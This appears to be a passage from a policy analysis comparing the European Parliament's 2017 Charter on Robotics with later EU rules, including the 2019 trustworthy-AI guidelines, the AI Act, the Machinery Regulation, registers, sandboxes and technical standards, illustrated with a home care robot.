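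One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software reduced the pollution from diesel cars only while inspectors were testing them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. None of the 19 students who remembered the scandal were willing to do it, whereas 12 of the other 44 were (p = 0.013). Perhaps real cases influence engineers more than principles do. But the researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already have been more careful.

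A later randomised trial with 225 IT students and professionals had a similar result. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) presented the ACM code in multimedia form to an experimental group and found no measurable effect on how people answered questions about ethical dilemmas and their own morality. They suggested that more active forms of teaching might work better.

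Both experiments measured people's stated intentions shortly after they saw a code. With around 30 students in each group, McNamara and colleagues could also have missed a small effect. A code may be more useful in a real workplace, where an engineer can cite it when refusing an order. Several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, but others found no difference. I would be cautious about generalizing from this evidence to all codes, but it suggests that merely publishing one changes little. The Parliament proposed little more than publication, since the Charter includes neither training for engineers nor penalties.

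Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with their managers, as McNamara and colleagues note, but did not go to the authorities. Under the Charter's heading on safety, they should have disclosed the danger promptly, but the Charter would not have protected them from dismissal. A 2019 EU directive now protects whistleblowers who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety and the environment. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report infringements of the Act.

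Between 2017 and 2019, Fleres and colleagues questioned 57 people at robotics laboratories in Britain, France and Italy, and 56% had not heard of Delvaux's draft. Many found the Parliament's code too vague, and one asked whether the rule against harm would allow a robot to kill a terrorist. Fleres and colleagues conclude that most roboticists would accept a compulsory code, but they give no figure for this. The participants answered after a seminar in which the researcher had pointed out weaknesses in the draft, which may have affected their opinions.

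### Guidelines and codes since 2017

The Commission's High-Level Expert Group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. The guidelines set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first three correspond to autonomy, non-maleficence and justice in the Charter. Explicability means that people should be able to understand what an AI system does and, as far as possible, why it reaches a decision. The December 2018 draft also included beneficence, but the final version does not list it as a principle.

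The group developed these principles into seven requirements, most of which have some counterpart in the engineers' code.

| Requirement of 2019 | Closest part of the 2017 engineers' code |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy; reversibility |
| Technical robustness and safety | Safety; precaution |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy |
| Transparency | Inclusiveness, but with no duty to explain a machine's decisions |
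| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Justice, but with nothing on biased data |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Accountability for social and environmental effects |
| Accountability | Accountability, but without audits or redress |

Both texts draw on medical ethics and fundamental rights, so their overlap does not prove that the expert group used the Charter. They also treat conflicts between values differently. The expert group accepted that such conflicts have no fixed solution and, instead of promising a hierarchy, asked developers to weigh the options, document their choice and take responsibility for it. Under this approach, the grocery company's engineers would have no ready answer about the collapsed man, but they would be expected to discuss such cases before the test and record what they decide.

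The guidelines were voluntary, like the Charter. After the European Parliament (2020) asked for binding rules, the AI Act made several subjects of the guidelines compulsory for high-risk systems, including human oversight and data governance. Its preamble also recommends the seven requirements as a basis for voluntary codes.

Research funding has given ethical principles some force outside the AI Act. SIENNA, an EU-funded project led by the University of Twente from 2017 to 2021, studied the ethics of genomics, human enhancement, and AI and robotics. Its researchers helped develop "ethics by design", a method for building ethical requirements into each stage of a system's development. In 2021, the Commission published guidance based on this work for researchers applying for EU funding.

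Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, must assess the ethical issues in their own projects, and experts review the more serious cases. The resulting conditions can become part of the grant agreement, which illustrates Nevejans's point that ethical rules can become binding through a contract. The process resembles the Charter's request that funding bodies ask for a risk assessment with every proposal, although the EU already reviewed the ethics of research projects before 2017.

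EUnited, the robotics industry association that complained about bureaucracy in 2017, has also published a "Charter of Robotics", on cooperation between robots and humans. According to Computer & Automation's *EUnited "Charter of Robotics" published*, the charter names ten areas for action and puts people first.

Article 95 of the AI Act requires the AI Office and the member states to encourage companies and their associations to draw up further voluntary codes, with the involvement of groups such as civil society organisations and researchers where appropriate. Under such a code, the maker of a low-risk robot could promise to meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems, or to follow the 2019 guidelines. The codes should have clear objectives and indicators to measure whether companies achieve them, which the Parliament's Charter lacked. The Commission must evaluate their impact and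 effectiveness by August 2028.

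## The licences, the robot register and technical standards

The last part of the Charter on Robotics consists of two "licences", one with thirteen rules for designers and one with eight for users. No authority issues them, nobody has to pass a test, and nobody can lose one for breaking its rules. Unlike a driving licence, they did not allow anything that would otherwise be illegal, because people were free to build and use robots without them.

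The European Parliament called the rules for designers and users "model licences" in paragraph 11 of the resolution, so members may have expected companies to copy them into contracts. A care company could have its customers accept the user rules when they rent a robot. This would be harder with the designers' rules, because the Charter does not specify who the other party to a designer's contract would be.

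### What the licences contain

Designers should build in privacy and security, avoid deceiving or exploiting vulnerable users, and work with potential users to assess a robot's benefits and risks. They should consider human mistakes as well as technical failures. They also need an ethics committee's approval before real-world tests.

The user licence contains promises, warnings and prohibitions. Users may operate a robot "without risk or fear of physical or psychological harm" and may expect it to perform any task for which it was explicitly designed. But they should be aware that any robot may have limited perception, understanding and movement. Rules cannot remove all risk from a machine strong enough to lift a person. EU consumer law is more useful to buyers because it requires sellers to repair, replace or refund goods that do not work as described.

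The word "licence" seems to have confused other members of the Parliament. In an opinion attached to Delvaux's report, the Industry Committee asked that recommendations on licences should "respect contractual freedom and leave room for innovative licensing regimes", and in the same sentence warned against new intellectual property rights. This would make sense for a commercial licence, such as one that lets a robot manufacturer use another company's navigation software, but it makes little sense for a list of rules for users that includes a ban on turning robots into weapons. The committee may have meant software licences in general, but it wanted the sentence in the annex, where the only licences in the adopted text are those in the Charter. The Legal Affairs Committee left the sentence out.

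### A care robot in the home

Suppose an 84-year-old woman lives alone with a robot that lifts her from bed into a wheelchair and uses cameras to detect falls. Either a care company operates the robot or her son bought it for her.

The applicable law depends on the purpose for which the manufacturer sells the robot. A robot meant to compensate for a disability or monitor an illness is normally a medical device. Otherwise it is machinery. The European Commission's online guide *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product in which AI can be high-risk.

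*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the digital omnibus on AI, made this distinction more important. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply directly to a medical robot from 2 August 2028 if an outside body has to assess its safety. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027.

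Under the Charter, designers should include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". EU law already required an emergency stop on most machines in 2017, and medical robots must also meet this requirement where it is relevant. Machinery law also addresses a danger that the Charter overlooks, by requiring that nothing a machine is holding may fall when its power fails. For example, cutting the power to a robot that has lifted someone halfway out of bed could drop them. The AI Act similarly requires that people can bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state".

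**Traceable decisions.** Under the designers' licence, people should be able to reconstruct the steps that led to a robot's decision. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under the Machinery Regulation, machines that learn or act with some autonomy must record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for a year. If the robot drops the woman, its log may show that it had registered a secure grip. The log need not show why the software made that mistake, although the licence's wording seems to require this. The machinery records are also meant for national authorities, not for the victim's family, although a court may be able to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence.

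**Identifiable as a robot.** The AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI is narrower than this rule, because it does not apply where the fact is obvious. A metal arm on wheels is obviously a machine, but a voice in a dark bedroom may not be, especially to someone with dementia. Authorities began enforcing the Act's transparency rules on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026), and the postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect the duty to disclose chatbots (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026). Neither the disclosure duty nor the identification rule covers the opposite mistake, in which the woman thinks she is alone with a machine while an employee watches through its cameras. Data protection law partly covers this case, since the care company must tell her who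 receives her data.

**Cameras off during intimate care.** The user licence provides for "the deactivation of video monitors during intimate procedures". No EU law is this specific. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the care company may process only the personal data it needs, so it would struggle to justify sending video of the woman's bath to its staff. But the robot may need to see her to lift her safely. It is probably best to let the robot use its sensors without storing or transmitting pictures, which the Charter's wording may allow.

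The GDPR does not apply to the son if he uses the robot purely for household purposes, but it applies to a manufacturer that stores the video on its own servers for its own use. In paragraph 20 of the resolution, the Parliament asked for clearer rules on cameras and sensors in robots. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, published guidelines on video devices in 2020, but they mainly concern surveillance cameras.

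**Explicit consent.** The user licence forbids users to gather, use or pass on anyone's personal data without that person's explicit consent. Like the consent rule for engineers, this is stricter than the GDPR, which also accepts grounds such as carrying out a contract or protecting someone's life. The GDPR sets tighter conditions for health data, but still lets a care provider process them without consent where necessary for health or social care. If the woman has advanced dementia and cannot consent, the licence would forbid her son to let the robot record that she has fallen. He would also need explicit consent from every visitor the camera records.

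The Charter's licence for users would forbid them to convert a robot into a weapon. EU product law contains no such general ban for private users. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, but a private person who modifies one for personal use does not. National criminal law and firearms rules would still apply to someone who mounted a gun on a robot, so this gap is probably small.

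In general, the Charter's requirements for private users go much further than those in EU law. The AI Act places duties on "deployers", who use AI systems under their own authority, but the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. A care company that uses a high-risk medical robot will be a deployer and have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to supervise the robot and keep its logs.

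If the robot is machinery, the company's position is less clear. The AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over to the Machinery Regulation cover the system's design and the manufacturer's duties, but not Article 26, which contains most of the deployer's duties. Workplace safety law still requires employers to protect their staff, but that duty does not cover the woman, who is a customer.

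### The robot register

The Parliament asked the Commission to decide which advanced robots belonged in the proposed register and to investigate whether the agency should run it. In paragraph 59 of the resolution, it also suggested that each robot could have an individual number in an EU register, linking it to a compensation fund. After an accident, the victim could use the number to find out the kind of fund, who had paid into it and the limits of its liability for property damage. The Parliament did not specify whether this would be the same register as the one for advanced robots.

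The compulsory insurance that the fund would supplement was to be broader than car insurance, which mainly covers drivers' mistakes. It was to take account of everyone who might be responsible, such as the programmer, manufacturer and owner. The Commission was to consider whether to have one fund for all smart autonomous robots or one for each category, and whether contributors should pay once, when a robot went on sale, or throughout its life. Regular payments would be harder to administer, because the register would have to record when people resold or scrapped robots.

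To explain an accident, investigators would need to know which software version the robot was running as well as the number on its body, because an update can change how the machine behaves. The Machinery Regulation helps because manufacturers must make it possible to trace the versions of safety software installed after a machine goes on sale, for five years after each installation.

The EU has no general register of robots, no compulsory insurance for robots as a class and no compensation fund of this kind. Other schemes cover some machines. Cars have number plates and compulsory insurance, and operators of many drones must register and display their registration number on the aircraft. Manufacturers of medical devices must have enough financial cover for their potential liability.

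### The AI Act's database

The AI Act also provides for an EU database, but a company makes one entry for an AI system, however many copies it sells.

| | Register proposed in 2017 | AI Act database |
|---|---|---|
| What it lists | Advanced robots, possibly with individual numbers | AI systems |
| Coverage | Categories for the Commission to choose | Mainly high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
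| Purpose | Tracing robots and finding who pays for damage | Public accountability and market surveillance |
| Who runs it | Possibly the proposed agency | The Commission |
| Who registers | Not specified | Providers, and public authorities that use the systems |
| Public access | Anyone interacting with a robot could look up its fund | Mostly public, but not for policing, migration and border control |
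| Insurance details | Fund, contributors and limits | None |

The woman's care robot would normally not appear in the database, because registration is not required for AI that is high-risk only as part of a product. It might appear if it recognised her emotions from her facial expressions, which the Act treats as a high-risk use in its own right. Even then, the entry would describe the system, not her individual robot.

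A provider may decide that its system poses no significant risk even though the system falls within a listed high-risk use. It must still register the system, but since the 2026 amendments it no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. National authorities can request the full assessment. The change saves companies some work but makes it harder for journalists and researchers to notice a doubtful decision.

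### Areas for testing robots

In paragraph 23, the European Parliament asked the Commission to draw up uniform criteria for member states to use when choosing areas where developers could test robots. Parliament considered tests in cities and on roads essential for discovering risks that do not show up in a laboratory.

EU law now regulates many such tests but has no common criteria for choosing where they take place. Each member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox by August 2027, a year later than the AI Act originally required. In a sandbox, companies develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The 2026 amendments also extended the Act's rules on real-world tests outside sandboxes to products such as medical devices and toys.

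The new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, cars and aircraft. A state that allows them must adopt a framework, notify the Commission and make its authorities cooperate over access to public infrastructure. The company and the authority must agree on a test plan, so an authority's silence does not appear to count as approval. Unlike the rules for other real-world tests, these frameworks need not require that people can reverse the system's decisions. This is sensible for machines, because a collision cannot be reversed. But a company that wants to test the same delivery robot in three countries may still have to meet a separate set of conditions in each.

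### How technical standards work

EU product laws usually set an aim and leave the technical details to standards. Machinery law, for example, requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of injury from moving parts but does not specify how hard a robot arm may press against a person. A 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) suggests limits for different parts of the body, such as 65 newtons for the face and 140 for the hand. Engineers can measure these forces, so each company does not have to decide for itself what limit is safe.

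A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission to the European standards organisations, whose committees include many experts from industry. Once they have written the standard, the Commission checks it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow the standard are then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer can choose another solution, but must show that it meets those requirements.

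In paragraph 22, the Parliament asked the Commission to continue working on international standards to protect consumers, prevent the EU market from fragmenting and set minimum safety levels at work where appropriate. It also wanted open standards and lawful reverse engineering, so that robots from different manufacturers could communicate with each other. It welcomed ISO/TC 299, the ISO committee that deals only with robotics. Much of this came from the Internal Market Committee, which acknowledged that many robotics standards already existed.

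In 2025, ISO published a revised version of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, replacing the 2011 edition. The revision sets out the requirements for safety functions in more detail, incorporates the guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, and adds cybersecurity requirements. It does not cover personal care robots, which have a separate standard, ISO 13482. That standard dates from 2014 and excludes medical devices.

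### Late standards and later deadlines

European standards for high-risk AI have taken much longer than planned. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated in October 2026, the standards organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

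In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, the European Union gives the late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It also mentions delays in setting up national authorities.

| AI systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
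| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a medical care robot in July 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch products shortly before the requirements take effect and to avoid major improvements afterwards.

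The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the AI Act too demanding for high-risk systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the amendments as mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only gained time. Her assessment fits the postponement but understates the change for machinery manufacturers, who will follow one main safety law instead of two.

Trade unionists have the opposite concern. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the amendments leave safeguards for machinery unsettled until August 2028. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise the driver's colleague and does not brake, and which keeps no record that would help the driver find out why. They also argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

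Ståhl and Romani's forklift example makes the gap look larger than it is. Machinery law already requires safe control systems, and the new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. The Regulation's duty to record safety decisions could cover the forklift, but it would not give the driver a right to see the data. Ståhl and Romani are right that standards cannot fill such a gap, because manufacturers do not have to follow them.

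The Commission must write the missing requirements in delegated acts, which are detailed rules that a law empowers it to adopt. These acts must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the aim is to reorganise manufacturers' obligations rather than remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the acts contain. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act, most of which are also unfinished.
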